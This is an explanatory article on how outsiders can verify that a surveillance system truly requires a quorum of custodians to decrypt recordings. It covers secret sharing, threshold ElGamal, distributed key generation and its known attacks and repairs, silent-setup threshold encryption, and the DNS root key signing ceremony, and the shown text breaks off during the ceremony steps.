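# How outsiders can check that a monitoring system really needs a quorum

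## What is a threshold gate on monitoring, and what counts as a bypass?

A threshold gate lets people read monitored data only when at least *t* of *n* designated parties take part. The data may be camera footage, messages, payment records or anything else an organisation collects and stores about people. Each designated party, or custodian, holds one share of a secret key, and any *t* custodians form a quorum, which is enough to unlock the data. Most monitoring systems have no such gate. One operator keeps the recordings, and anyone with the right administrator account can watch them.

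The idea grew out of key escrow, a 1990s line of work in which trusted parties hold key material so that investigators can open encrypted communications. Fetzer, Klooß and colleagues point out in *Universally Composable Auditable Surveillance* the standing worry about escrow, that someone who corrupts the trusted parties can secretly use the keys against one politician or everybody. Spreading the key over several custodians makes this harder. But people outside the system cannot see the key, the custodians' computers or the inside of the cameras, so they have only the operator's word that a quorum is necessary, and checking that claim is a different problem from building the gate.

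### A city with nine custodians

Suppose a city runs a network of street cameras and promises that nobody can watch a recording unless five of nine custodians agree. The custodians might include a court, a data protection office, a university and a bar association. Working designs exist for all the parts of such a system. *Video Surveillance* (Schaffer and Schartner, 2005) describes a camera network in which several people must cooperate to decrypt anything. *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance* (Coşkun, Çolhak and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that detects violence on video and requires a vote to unlock the clip. Its default threshold is a strict majority, which for nine members is five. Any five custodians can then open a recording, and any five can block one by refusing. The city can also lose four key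 shares to fire or carelessness and still read its footage.

The cameras must be able to encrypt recordings without being able to decrypt them, so the system uses public-key encryption. Anyone who has the public key can encrypt, but decrypting requires the matching private key. Each camera holds only the public key of the pair, so a thief who steals a camera gets no key to older footage. Because public-key operations are too slow for video, Schaffer and Schartner have each camera create a new ordinary key for every short interval, encrypt the interval's video with that key, and then encrypt the key itself with the public key. The camera sends the video to one server and the encrypted interval key to another. Each interval key decrypts only its own interval, so keeping intervals short limits how much footage each key can reveal. The nine custodians share among them the private key, which decrypts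 the interval keys.

### Splitting a secret

Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) showed how to divide a secret so that any *k* pieces rebuild it and *k* − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it. The method hides the secret as a number in a curve. In the smallest useful case, the curve is a straight line and any two custodians can rebuild the secret.

All the arithmetic is modulo 11, so we keep only the remainder after division by 11. Let the secret be 9. A dealer picks a random slope, say 4, and gives each custodian one point on the line 9 + 4*x*. Custodian 1 gets 9 + 4 = 13, which is 2 modulo 11. Custodian 2 gets 17, which is 6, and custodian 3 gets 21, which is 10. The secret is the height of the line at *x* = 0, a point the dealer gives to no one.

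Two points determine a line, so custodians 1 and 2 can calculate its value at zero, which is the secret. They compute 2·2 − 6 = −2, which is 9 modulo 11. This works for any secret *s* and slope *a*, because 2(*s* + *a*) − (*s* + 2*a*) = *s*. Custodians 2 and 3 need different multipliers but get the same secret, since 3·6 − 2·10 is also −2.

On their own, custodian 1 knows only that the line has height 2 at *x* = 1. A secret of 0 would fit with a slope of 2, a secret of 1 with a slope of 1, and each of the other nine candidates with exactly one slope. Because the dealer drew the slope at random, the share leaves all eleven secrets equally likely, and more computing power cannot narrow them down.

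For five of nine, the line becomes a curve with four random coefficients:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴

Custodian *i* holds *f*(*i*). Five points determine the curve, while four points are compatible with every possible secret. A quorum recovers *s* as a weighted sum of its shares,

*s* = Σ λᵢ · *f*(*i*), where λᵢ is the product of *j* / (*j* − *i*) over the other members *j* of the quorum.

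The weights depend only on which custodians take part. For custodians 1 and 2 in the small example, they are 2/(2 − 1) = 2 and 1/(1 − 2) = −1, the multipliers used above. Real systems replace 11 with a huge prime, such as the 2⁵²¹ − 1 used by Coşkun and colleagues.

The dealer knows the whole secret, which conflicts with the claim that nobody does. Custodians can avoid this by creating their shares jointly, without a dealer.

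### Opening one recording without rebuilding the key

If five custodians pooled their shares to rebuild the private key, whoever ran the computation could then decrypt every recording in the archive without needing a quorum again. Threshold decryption avoids this by having each custodian apply its share to one encrypted item and hand over only the result. Five of these results are enough to decrypt that item.

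Schaffer and Schartner use ElGamal encryption, which the numbers from the small example can illustrate. Modulo 23, the powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps, so exponents follow arithmetic modulo 11. The private key is 9, so the public key is 2⁹ = 512, which is 6 modulo 23.

To lock the interval key 8, a camera picks a random number, say 2, and computes 2² = 4. It also computes a mask from the public key, 6² = 36 = 13, and multiplies the interval key by it to get 8·13 = 104 = 12. The camera sends the pair (4, 12) to the key server and deletes everything else.

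Unlocking the pair requires the mask, 13, which is 4⁹ modulo 23. Custodian 1 raises 4 to the power of its share, 2, and hands over 16. Custodian 2 raises 4 to the power of its share, 6, gets 4096, and hands over its remainder modulo 23, which is 2. The weights 2 and −1 serve as exponents, so the combined result is 16² / 2 = 128, which is 13 modulo 23. The interval key is 8, because 13 × 8 = 104, which is 12 modulo 23.

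No one computed the private key at any step. An onlooker could find custodian 1's share from the value 16 by trial and error because the numbers here are so small, but with numbers hundreds of digits long, no publicly known method does this in reasonable time on ordinary computers. The partial results are useless for the next recording because the camera picks a new random number for each recording.

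Coşkun and colleagues use a simpler design, in which software creates a new key for every incident, splits it among the members, and rebuilds it after a successful vote. A rebuilt key exposes only one clip. But the server holds each whole key when it encrypts the clip, and outsiders have to trust that it then deletes the key.

### Two published designs

Liu, Ryan and Chen presented their accountable escrow system for encrypted email in 2014. Users keep their private keys and escrow only the ability to decrypt, through a key exchange that involves the custodians. A government that wants to read a message asks the custodians, who apply their own private keys and record the request in a public log. Voters can then see how much decryption takes place, and political parties can campaign to increase or reduce it.

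Nuñez, Agudo and Lopez (2019), in *Escrowed decryption protocols for lawful interception of encrypted data*, explain that all the custodians must cooperate in two successive rounds, so the threshold is *n* of *n* and one refusal or one broken server stops an opening. The custodians must also not collude, because together they could decrypt any message whose full ciphertext they had. Fetzer and colleagues add that thieves could steal the custodians' keys, and that governments know exactly who the custodians are.

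Nuñez and colleagues changed the mathematics so that custodians convert a ciphertext into one that only the investigating authority can open. The custodians never see the message, and one version of the scheme needs only *t* of the *n* custodians. The scheme still makes the considerable assumption that custodians are "honest-but-curious", meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from it. The model excludes collusion between the authority and the custodians because a corrupt opening is the same computation as a lawful one.

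The 2023 protocol of Fetzer and colleagues, from the KASTEL security group in Karlsruhe, relies less on any fixed set of people. It adds surveillance under warrant to another service, such as an anonymous messenger. At regular intervals, such as every month, each user and the operator jointly generate a random secret that could later expose that user's identity. The operator keeps one half of the secret. The user encrypts the other half under the public key of a committee whose members hold shares of the private key, and the operator stores the encrypted half.

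To get the secret, police first need a warrant signed by a judge. The operator then gives them its half and the encrypted half. The police post a request on a public ledger with a proof that they hold a valid warrant. The proof does not reveal whom the warrant names. Each committee member checks the proof and returns a partial decryption that only the police can read. Committees change at regular intervals, and each one re-shares the key to the next. Members stay anonymous until they have posted their one message, so an attacker does not know whom to bribe until it is too late.

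Fetzer and colleagues assume that the judge and the auditor, who can read every warrant, are honest. They allow an attacker to control some of the machines from which the system draws its committees, up to a limit slightly below the threshold fraction. A corrupt committee majority cannot recover a secret without the operator's half, but if the majority and the operator work together, they can open everything. Someone who stole the judge's signing key could also obtain secrets until the court noticed warrants on the ledger that it had never signed. The protocol is not yet practical, since every ciphertext in the messenger example takes up at least 1.5 megabytes.

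The city could add the second lock by keeping half of each interval key itself. Five custodians would then still be necessary but no longer sufficient. The simpler gate is enough for the rest of this discussion.

### From the camera to the reader

Encryption covers only part of a recording's life. The table follows one clip through the city's system.

| Where the clip is | Readable there? | What is present |
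|---|---|---|
| Camera sensor and memory | Yes | Raw frames |
| Analysis software | Yes | Frames under examination by the detector |
| Encryption step | Yes, briefly | The clip and its key, side by side |
| Storage servers | No | Encrypted video, encrypted interval key, readable labels such as time and place |
| Custodians' devices, before they combine results | No | Shares and partial results |
| The reader's computer | Yes | The decrypted clip |
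| Anywhere the reader sends it | Yes | Files, screenshots, court exhibits |

How much happens before encryption depends on the design. Schaffer and Schartner encrypt inside the camera, so footage can leave the camera already encrypted. In the prototype by Coşkun and colleagues, a server program continuously examines the camera streams for violence. The program records a segment only when the detector flags violence, then encrypts it and deletes what the paper calls the "transient plaintext copy". The gate therefore covers only the flagged clips. The program also processes all the other footage in readable form, without any vote by the custodians.

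Coşkun and colleagues list rogue administrators among the threats they guard against. An administrator with access only to the database gets nothing but ciphertext, but one who controls the running program could save frames before they are encrypted. The prototype is a feasibility demonstration, and Coşkun and colleagues call for stronger key management and tamper-evident logs before it is deployed. Even with those improvements, the frames would be unencrypted while the detector processes them, because it works on ordinary video.

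Footage is also readable after a quorum agrees to open it. In Schaffer and Schartner's scheme, the custodians broadcast their partial results to one another, so each one recovers the interval key and decrypts the video. If the city did the same, one opening would leave readable footage on at least five computers. In the schemes of Nuñez and colleagues and of Fetzer and colleagues, only the authority that made the request can combine the results, which reduces the number of readers to one. In either case, the threshold stops applying once the clip is open, so a saved copy can be watched again without anyone's agreement.

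### What counts as a bypass

A bypass is any way to read the monitored data without a quorum. A technician who copies frames from the detector's memory has one. So do a contractor who installed the system and kept the whole private key, and an official who has collected five custodians' smartcards. A camera that encrypts each interval key twice, once for the custodians and once for the police, contains a bypass even though its threshold gate works correctly.

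A bad decision by a real quorum is not a bypass. If five custodians take bribes and open the record of a journalist's movements, the system has still worked as its builders said it would. Coşkun and colleagues treat approval by enough members as a governance decision, not a failure of the cryptography, and that seems the right place to draw the line. Five custodians who answer to one boss are closer to a bypass, because all five shares are used but one person makes the decision, and the city promised that it would take five parties.

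Someone could also collect enough lost smartcards that hold shares to open recordings. To prevent this, Schaffer and Schartner propose refreshing all shares at intervals without changing the private key, which makes old cards useless.

Some published designs have a built-in bypass that their designers acknowledge. In the scheme of Nuñez and colleagues, the authority that certifies users' keys can take over the custodians' role, so that authority and the police could read messages without any custodian taking part. Nuñez and colleagues also note that an earlier proposal, by Kroll and others, assumes a telephone company that stores its call records unencrypted. The gate in that proposal controls what investigators receive, but the company can read the records at any time.

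What counts as a bypass also depends on what "the monitored data" includes. Coşkun and colleagues store metadata next to each encrypted clip, and an alert that reports violence at a certain camera at 21:04 reveals information before anyone has voted. The city's promise concerns recordings, so one saved frame is a bypass but the alert alone is not. A list of number plates that software has extracted from the footage is a harder case. A city that wants outsiders to test its promise should state in writing beforehand which of these count as bypasses.

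### Five claims in one promise

"Nobody can watch unless five of nine agree" sounds like a single statement. To believe it, an outsider has to accept five:

1. Nobody ever held the whole key.
2. The custodians are independent.
3. The running system is the one that reviewers examined.
4. The system records every opening.
5. No readable copy exists outside the gate.

A gate could refuse everyone except a true quorum without keeping a record of openings, but then outsiders could not tell whether five custodians were reviewing requests carefully or approving whatever arrived.

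Claims 1 to 4 all allow positive evidence, meaning something an outsider can examine that would probably look different if the claim were false. When custodians create a key together, they exchange messages that they can keep and publish. Employment contracts, ownership records and funding show who depends on whom. A processor can sign a statement about the program it has loaded. A custodian can refuse to compute a partial result until the request is in a public log. None of this is proof. Even if the key was created correctly, five custodians could later meet in private and rebuild it, and the published messages would look the same. Still, each additional piece of evidence rules out another way of cheating.

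The claim that no readable copy exists outside the gate is true only if there is none anywhere, including in the cameras' memory, the detector's temporary files, the backup tapes, and the laptop of a contractor who fixed a fault two years ago. Making a copy leaves no mark on the custodians' shares or in the log. Finding one copy refutes the claim, but an inspector who searches every server in the city's data centre and finds none has evidence only about those servers on that day.

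## Can a key be created so that nobody ever holds it whole?

Yes, distributed key generation (DKG) does this. The custodians exchange messages and end up with one public key, and each holds a share of the matching private key. No person or machine ever computes the whole private key. Brandão and Peralta (2026) write in the US standards agency's *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* that "the key is never assembled in one place".

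The alternative is a trusted dealer who splits the key into shares, as in Shamir's scheme. While the dealer's computer holds the whole key, whoever controls that computer can copy it. Copying does not change the nine shares, so the custodians cannot detect it later, and the dealer cannot prove that it deleted everything. An outsider therefore has only the dealer's word that nobody has used a copy to bypass the quorum. Refreshing the shares does not change the private key, so a copy would still work. Switching to a new key protects only new footage, because anyone who kept the old key and the old encrypted files can still open them.

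Most of the practical experience with DKG comes from elections, where several trustees share the key that decrypts the votes. *REACTIVE*, by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, reviews the protocols that real voting systems use, and many of its findings apply unchanged to a camera network.

### Pedersen's protocol, step by step

The election systems with a true threshold all follow a design that Torben Pedersen published in 1991. Each custodian acts as the dealer of its own secret, and the private key is the sum of these secrets, which nobody ever computes.

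In this example, any two of three custodians should be able to open a recording. As before, secrets and shares are numbers modulo 11, and published values are powers of 2 modulo 23.

Each custodian picks a random line and keeps it secret. If the three custodians choose 3 + 2*x*, 5 + 4*x* and 1 + 9*x*, the constants 3, 5 and 1 are their contributions to the key. In a five-of-nine gate, each custodian would pick a polynomial with five random coefficients.

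**Public commitments.** Each custodian raises 2 to the power of each coefficient of its line and publishes the results. Custodian 1 publishes 2³ = 8 and 2² = 4. It can't later switch to a different line, because only the exponent 3 gives 8 and only the exponent 2 gives 4. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can work out a coefficient from its published value.

Each custodian calculates the height of its line at 1, 2 and 3 and privately sends each height, called a share, to the custodian with the matching number.

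| | Secret line | Published | Share for custodian 1 | Share for custodian 2 | Share for custodian 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian 1 | 3 + 2*x* | 8, 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Custodian 2 | 5 + 4*x* | 9, 16 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Custodian 3 | 1 + 9*x* | 2, 6 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Combined | 9 + 4*x* | 6, 16 | 2 | 6 | 10 |

**The share check.** Custodian 2 has received a 7 from custodian 1 and wants to know whether it lies on the line to which custodian 1 has committed. It computes 2⁷ = 128, which is 13 modulo 23. Then it computes the same value from the commitments, 8 · 4² = 128 = 13. The two agree because multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents, so 8 · 4² is 2 to the power of 3 + 2·2. If custodian 1 had sent an 8 instead, custodian 2 would have got 2⁸ = 3 and would have complained. For a curve with more coefficients, the recipient *j* checks that

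2^(share) = *K*₀ · *K*₁^*j* · *K*₂^(*j*²) · …

where *K*₀, *K*₁, *K*₂ and so on are the sender's commitments. Cryptographers call a scheme with such a check verifiable secret sharing. It stops a dealer from handing out shares that do not fit together.

**The combined key.** The public key is the product of the first commitments, 8 · 9 · 2 = 144, which is 6 modulo 23. Each custodian adds up the column of shares meant for it, including the one from its own line, and keeps the sum. The sums, 2, 6 and 10, lie on the line 9 + 4*x*, so they are the same shares as in the earlier example with a dealer and decrypt in the same way.

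The private key is again 9, but this time nobody has computed it. Custodian 1 knows the constant of its own line, 3. For each of the other two lines, it knows one point and two commitments. A line through that point could have any constant, and Custodian 1 cannot reverse the commitments when the numbers are realistically large.

### The custodian who publishes last

Pedersen's protocol has a weakness when the threshold is high. Benaloh and colleagues demonstrate it on a three-of-three gate, where opening a recording should require all three custodians.

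Each custodian now needs a curve with three coefficients and publishes three commitments. Suppose custodians 1 and 2 publish first, and their first commitments are again 8 and 9. Custodian 3 waits to see them, then picks 7 as the private key of the whole system. The public key must then be 2⁷ = 13 modulo 23, so custodian 3 needs a first commitment that gives 13 when multiplied by 8 · 9. It publishes 12, because 8 · 9 · 12 = 864 = 13 modulo 23.

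Custodian 3 does not know the exponent behind its commitment, as an honest custodian would. (It could find the exponent by trial here, but not with numbers of realistic size.) It therefore has no curve from which to calculate shares, and must hide this from custodian 1. It sends custodian 1 an arbitrary share, 4, and picks an arbitrary second commitment, 18. Then it solves for a third commitment that makes the share check pass, which is 12, the same as the first. Custodian 1 computes 12 · 18 · 12 = 2592 = 16, compares it with 2⁴ = 16, and accepts the share. Custodian 2 is colluding and does not complain about its own share.

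The system's public key is now 13, and custodian 3 can read everything with the private key 7. The published messages follow the same statistical pattern as those of an honest run, so studying them afterwards does not reveal the cheating.

According to Benaloh and colleagues, the attack works whenever the honest custodians together receive too few shares to reconstruct a cheater's secret. Two honest custodians are also too few in the three-of-three gate, so it is weaker than the example suggests. Custodian 3 can cheat without an accomplice. It chooses the shares 4 for custodian 1 and 7 for custodian 2 in advance, then solves for the two remaining commitments together. They are again 18 and 12, and custodian 2's check, 12 · 18² · 12⁴ = 13 = 2⁷, passes too.

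In general, *n* − *t* + 1 cheaters are enough to control the key under the plain protocol. For five of nine, that is five custodians, who could open any recording anyway. For seven of nine, it is three, so a city that raised its threshold from five to seven to reassure its critics would reduce the number of cheaters needed.

An honest majority closes the gap for a threshold of five. Five honest custodians check five shares from each colleague, and five points determine a curve, including its constant. A cheater who can produce five matching shares can therefore calculate the constant, which is the exponent behind its first commitment. The cheater in the attack cannot know that exponent, because it got the 12 by dividing 13 by 8 and 9, which makes the exponent depend on the secrets of custodians 1 and 2. Pedersen assumed from the start that *n* is at least 2*t* − 1, and five of nine just meets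 this condition.

### Two repairs, and a proof that missed the problem

One fix removes the advantage of going last. Every custodian first publishes a hash of its commitments, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing useful about them but matches no other values. The custodians reveal the commitments themselves only after all the hashes are public. Custodian 3 then has to choose its numbers before it sees the 8 and the 9.

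The other repair makes each custodian prove, usually with a Schnorr proof, that it knows the exponent behind its commitment, without revealing that exponent. Suppose custodian 1 wants to show that it knows the exponent of 8, which is 3.

1. It picks a random number, say 6, and publishes 2⁶ = 18.
2. It receives a challenge, say 5. In practice it calculates the challenge by hashing the published values, so that it cannot pick a convenient one.
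3. It answers with 6 + 5·3 = 21, which is 10 modulo 11.
4. Anyone can check that 2¹⁰ = 12 and that 18 · 8⁵ = 12.

The random 6 hides the 3 in the answer. Someone who could answer two different challenges for the same 18 could calculate the exponent from the difference between the answers, so a person who does not know the exponent can prepare for at most one challenge. With numbers as large as those used in practice, the chance of receiving that challenge is negligible. Custodian 3 therefore could not give this proof for its 12.

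ElectionGuard, an open-source toolkit for verifiable elections, uses Schnorr proofs. ElectionGuard's *Key Ceremony* describes how each guardian (its word for a custodian) creates a key pair, a proof and a polynomial, then uses the polynomial to make backup shares for the others. In the voting system Belenios, each trustee instead proves that it knows its final share, the sum it keeps at the end. This also stops the attack, because custodian 3 does not know a constant that its final share depends on. Benaloh and colleagues found no earlier use of this variant and wrote a security proof for it. The proof covers every threshold as long as fewer than *t* trustees cheat. It also assumes that the attacker chooses in advance whom to corrupt, that the trustees can send each other shares secretly, and that they all see the same public messages.

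Belenios needed a new security proof because the old one was wrong. *Distributed ElGamal à la Pedersen* (Cortier, Galindo and colleagues, 2013) presented a dealerless scheme for the voting system Helios, with a free choice of threshold, a security proof and an open-source implementation. Benaloh and colleagues showed that the protocol is insecure when most trustees are dishonest. The proof relied on at least *t* trustees carrying out the share check, which an honest majority would guarantee, but the free choice of threshold meant the scheme could be used without one. Susan Langford had described attacks of this type in 1996. The Belenios specification cites the 2013 paper for the security of its key generation, and Belenios avoided the flaw only because its protocol departs slightly from the paper. A reviewer who read the specification and looked up the proof would have found nothing wrong.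 To discover the flaw, or to establish that Belenios did not have it, the reviewer had to compare the messages the software sends with the ones in the proof.

Helios and the Swiss internet voting system use a much simpler protocol. Each trustee makes its own key pair and publishes the public half with a Schnorr proof, and the product of all the public halves is the system's key. Benaloh and colleagues estimate that this takes a dozen lines of Python, few enough for a knowledgeable trustee to read during the session. The full threshold protocol has several rounds of secret messages, and even an expert would be uncomfortable having to check its code under the same conditions. But the simple version can't decrypt anything unless every trustee takes part. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that the International Association for Cryptologic Research had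 to annul its own Helios election in 2025 because one of three trustees had lost his key. Three trustees around a table can easily fix this by each giving a copy of their private key to the neighbour on their left, so that any two of them have all three keys. For a quorum of five out of nine, copying keys becomes unwieldy, and a threshold protocol is the better choice.

### Can a few custodians influence the key without learning it?

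*Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* (Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk, 2007) showed that an attacker who controls a few parties in Pedersen's original key-generation protocol can make some keys more likely than others.

An attacker can use complaints to influence the key. When enough custodians complain about a colleague, the group drops that colleague's contribution. In the two-of-three example, the public key is 6 with custodian 3's contribution and 8 · 9 = 72 = 3 without it. The attacker can arrange a dispute over that contribution, calculate both keys, and then decide whether to let the group exclude it. If the attacker wants a key with a property that half of all keys have, such as being even, choosing between two keys raises the chance of success from one half to about three quarters.

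Gennaro and colleagues designed a protocol that removes the bias but requires extra communication. The custodians first share their secrets under commitments that reveal nothing, then settle who stays in. They publish the values that determine the public key only after that, when nobody can change the result by leaving.

For a threshold gate, this bias seems a minor defect. An attacker who has biased the public key towards even numbers still does not know the private key. Gennaro and colleagues found that Pedersen's protocol is good enough for some uses, including a type of threshold signature, and *Aggregatable Distributed Key Generation* proves, under new security definitions, that existing DKGs are sufficient for threshold ElGamal encryption, which the cameras use. The attack by the custodian who publishes last is a bigger concern for an outside reviewer, because it gives that custodian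 the entire key.

### What a bystander can check

Suppose the nine custodians put all their public messages on a website. Anyone with a laptop can then do several things:

- Count the commitments. Five from each custodian mean curves with five coefficients, so a threshold of five.
- Multiply the last commitments together and make sure that the result is not 1. In the two-of-three example it is 4 · 16 · 6 = 16. If it were 1, the slopes would cancel out, the combined line would be flat, and every share would be the private key itself.
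- Check the proofs of knowledge, which rule out a custodian who built its contribution from the others'.
- Multiply the first commitments and compare the result with the public key that the city has announced.
- Calculate 2 to the power of each custodian's final share, without learning the share. For custodian 1 this is 6 · 16 = 96 = 4, and the share is indeed 2.

The last of these stays useful for years. When custodian 1 helps to open a recording, it can attach a proof, similar to Schnorr's, that it used the exponent behind this 4. Others can then identify a custodian who submits a wrong result to sabotage an opening.

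The shares are private, so if custodian 2 complains that custodian 1 sent it a bad share, bystanders cannot tell which of the two is lying. The accused can settle this by publishing the disputed share, but that exposes a piece of the secret, and the protocol needs rules for who gets excluded and when. Publicly verifiable secret sharing removes the need for complaints. Each custodian encrypts every share to its recipient, publishes the encrypted shares, and adds a proof that each one contains the value that matches the commitments. Anyone can verify this proof without being able to decrypt the shares. For custodian 2's share of 7, the proof would link the encrypted share to the number 13, which anyone can calculate from the commitments 8 and 4.

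Checking all this takes little computing power. In experiments with the DKG from *Aggregatable Distributed Key Generation*, verifying the whole transcript took 359 milliseconds for 64 parties and 42.2 seconds for 8,192. A journalist's laptop could easily handle nine custodians. The drawback is that the encrypted shares stay public, so someone who steals the decryption keys of five custodians years later can recover their shares from the website, even if the custodians have erased their own copies.

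The transcript also has to be the one that the custodians saw. In many systems, the organiser's server passes messages between the custodians, who need each other's encryption keys to send shares secretly. If the server replaces these keys with its own, it can read each share and encrypt it again for the real recipient. In the example, it would see the 7 and the 9 that custodian 1 sends to the others, which are two points on custodian 1's line. From these it can calculate custodian 1's secret, 3, and it can find the other custodians' secrets, 5 and 1, in the same way. All the share checks pass and the public key is correct, but the organiser has the private key. Publicly verifiable shares do not prevent this by themselves, because the proofs would be valid for the false keys.

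To prevent this, the custodians have to compare what each of them saw. Verificatum's developers, who make another election system, suggest that the operators meet in person with their laptops and compare fingerprints of their files. In Belenios, each trustee checks that its own certificate appears in the published set. The current version of ElectionGuard produces a guardian record, which the guardians must verify at the end of key generation. Each guardian hashes the record and compares the result with a hash of what it saw itself. Benaloh and colleagues caution against the convenient option of having one central authority certify all the keys, because that authority could then do what the server did.

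A bystander cannot make this comparison for the custodians. One person could also invent nine custodians, run the protocol among them, and publish a flawless transcript while holding all nine shares. The transcript becomes evidence only when nine identifiable people confirm, through channels the city does not control, that they sent the messages under their names.

### Setup without any exchange of messages

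Many of these difficulties arise because the custodians must exchange messages to create the key, which a newer type of encryption avoids. *Threshold Encryption with Silent Setup* (Garg, Kolonelos and colleagues) describes a scheme in which each custodian creates a key pair alone and publishes the public half. Anyone can then calculate the encryption key from the nine public halves by a fixed rule. The custodians exchange no private shares that a server could intercept, and an outsider can repeat the whole setup.

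The scheme replaces shared decryption with signatures, so no joint private key ever exists. To lock a recording's key, the camera draws a random tag and encrypts the key so that decrypting it requires signatures on that tag from at least *t* of the listed custodians. Custodians who agree to an opening sign the tag, and anyone who has five signatures can unlock the recording.

Garg and colleagues implemented the scheme and measured its performance. Encryption takes less than 7 milliseconds, and a custodian's signature takes less than 1. For a committee of 1,024, combining the results takes about 200 milliseconds. Preparing the public keys takes under 28 seconds and is done only once. A ciphertext is 768 bytes, about eight times the size of an ElGamal ciphertext but negligible compared with the video itself.

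The encrypting device chooses the threshold separately for each ciphertext. Garg and colleagues present this as an advantage, and for many uses it is. In a city's camera network, however, it makes the threshold a setting in the camera's software. If a camera encrypts with *t* = 1, any single custodian can open the recording, and no one could tell from the published keys. With Pedersen's protocol, the custodians fix the threshold when they create the key.

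The scheme also brings back a form of dealer, because someone has to create its common reference string, a list of public numbers that every participant uses. Like the string used in KZG commitments, it is built from powers of a secret number. That number is a trapdoor. Anyone who knows it can satisfy the scheme's equations without any custodian's signature and open every recording, so whoever creates the string has to delete it.

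This is less bad than having a dealer make the city's own key. Many people can create a string together, each contributing a secret, and the trapdoor stays unknown if at least one of them deletes theirs. The string also isn't specific to one city, so the city could adopt one that thousands of strangers have made. An outsider who hears that a gate has "no trusted setup" should still ask where the public parameters came from.

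### Standards in 2026

A city cannot yet buy a certified DKG. The document by Brandão and Peralta, published in January 2026, is a call for proposals. It asks teams of cryptographers for specifications, open-source code and measurements of threshold schemes. NIST wants to open these schemes to public analysis before it makes any recommendations. Submitters must prove that their schemes withstand participants who actively break the rules, and must discuss how to recover from attackers who corrupt custodians one after another.

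NIST reports that teams had presented 60 preview write-ups in three rounds by October 2026. Seventeen of them list key generation among their categories, mostly as a companion to a signature scheme, and only TORTL deals with key generation alone. NIST planned to confirm the deadlines for full submissions after the third round.

Researchers are still discussing what "secure" should mean for threshold public-key encryption. Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) observe that security definitions "have remained varied", and they try to establish minimal ones because NIST's work had made the question urgent. If two products both advertise a security proof, the proofs may therefore establish different properties.

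Quantum computers are another concern, particularly for stored footage. The commitments in Pedersen's protocol are safe only because nobody can work out the exponents, and a large quantum computer could. Brandão and Peralta warn that publishing such commitments to a key can make a system vulnerable even if its encryption would otherwise resist quantum attacks. ElGamal is vulnerable even without the commitments, because a large quantum computer could find the private key from the public key alone. Anyone who copies the city's encrypted archive today could open it without the custodians once such a computer exists. Some of the NIST proposals address this. In February 2026, *PQarrots* (Borin, 2026) described a planned suite with threshold decryption and its own DKG. The suite is based on isogenies, a branch of mathematics that cryptographers hope will withstand quantum computers.

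### What a perfect transcript leaves open

Outsiders have good reason to believe that nobody held the whole key during its creation if nine real custodians have confirmed the transcript, the proofs are valid, and the protocol is one of the repaired versions. This still assumes that fewer than five custodians were cheating and that the other custodians' computers did what the protocol required.

Outsiders can't tell from the transcript whether custodians later pooled their shares. The transcript also wouldn't reveal a program that carries out every step correctly but sends each share to its manufacturer. Benaloh and colleagues found that election trustees typically all use software and hardware from a single source, so one such program could collect a quorum of shares without any custodian intending it.

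The transcript also doesn't show which public key the cameras use. Benaloh and colleagues stress that trustees need a way to verify that the election uses the key they generated, and not a replacement that somebody else controls. Voters can look up the key on a public bulletin board, but a street camera keeps its copy in memory. If a technician has loaded the public key 13 instead of 6, anyone who knows the matching secret key, 7, can decrypt the footage. The custodians would discover a simple swap at the first opening, because their shares would not produce the right interval key. But a camera that locks each interval key once with 6 and once with 13 would pass that test every time.

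## What does a public key ceremony prove to people who were not in the room?

In a key ceremony, the participants create or use the key in one room, follow a script that others can read in advance, and film the session. This lets people elsewhere judge who was there, and gives them evidence that a transcript cannot about which devices calculated the numbers and what people carried out afterwards.

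In the city's case, the most useful minute of film would show nine recognisable people, each with their own laptop, reading out a fingerprint of all the messages they had seen. The transcript's value depends on comparing these fingerprints, and the film would let outsiders watch that comparison.

The best-known public ceremonies protect a key that only signs data. Someone who steals a signing key has to show the forged signature to somebody, who may notice, but someone who steals a decryption key can read data without alerting anyone. A camera network therefore needs stronger evidence than the ceremonies below provide.

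### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. To prevent forged translations, domain operators can sign their entries, and the operator of the level above confirms each operator's key with its own signature. This chain of signatures ends at a single key, the root key signing key (KSK). IANA, the part of the non-profit organisation ICANN that manages the top level of the system, keeps the KSK at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. About four times a year, IANA holds a ceremony at one of these sites and uses the KSK to sign the working keys for the next three months. The company Verisign uses those working keys for everyday signing.

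IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) gives each participant control over one obstacle.

| Role | Holders | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | At least 2 | The session itself, and a guard key that fits every safe deposit box |
| Internal witness | At least 2 | Entry to the safe room, together with the administrator |
| Safe controller 1 | 2 per site | The combination of the safe that contains the HSMs |
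| Safe controller 2 | 2 per site | The combination of the safe that contains the deposit boxes |
| Crypto officer | 7 per site | The second key to one deposit box, with a smartcard inside |
| Recovery key share holder | 7 in total | A share of the key that encrypts the backups, stored away from both sites |

The operator appoints the people in the first four roles. The officers and share holders come from the internet's technical community. They are not affiliated with ICANN or Verisign, and no contract requires them to attend.

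According to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020), using the KSK takes at least seven people: an administrator, a witness, a controller for each safe, and three of the seven officers. Assuming that 5 per cent of the people in these roles are dishonest, IANA puts the chance of finding a group that could collude at less than one in a million.

The arithmetic is correct. With seven officers, the chance that at least three are dishonest is about 0.38 per cent. If each of the other four posts has two holders, the chance that at least one of a pair is dishonest is 9.75 per cent. Multiplying gives 0.0038 × 0.0975⁴, or about one in three million. But multiplying is only valid if people turn dishonest independently. If the operator ordered its own staff to cooperate, the four staff posts would offer no protection, and the chance would rise to 0.38 per cent, or about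 one in 270.

A signing session runs roughly as follows:

1. The administrator and a witness enter the safe room with the controllers, who open the two safes. Each officer opens a deposit box together with the administrator and takes out a smartcard.
2. The administrator starts the signing computer from a disc.
3. Three officers' cards go into the HSM, one after another, which makes it ready to sign.
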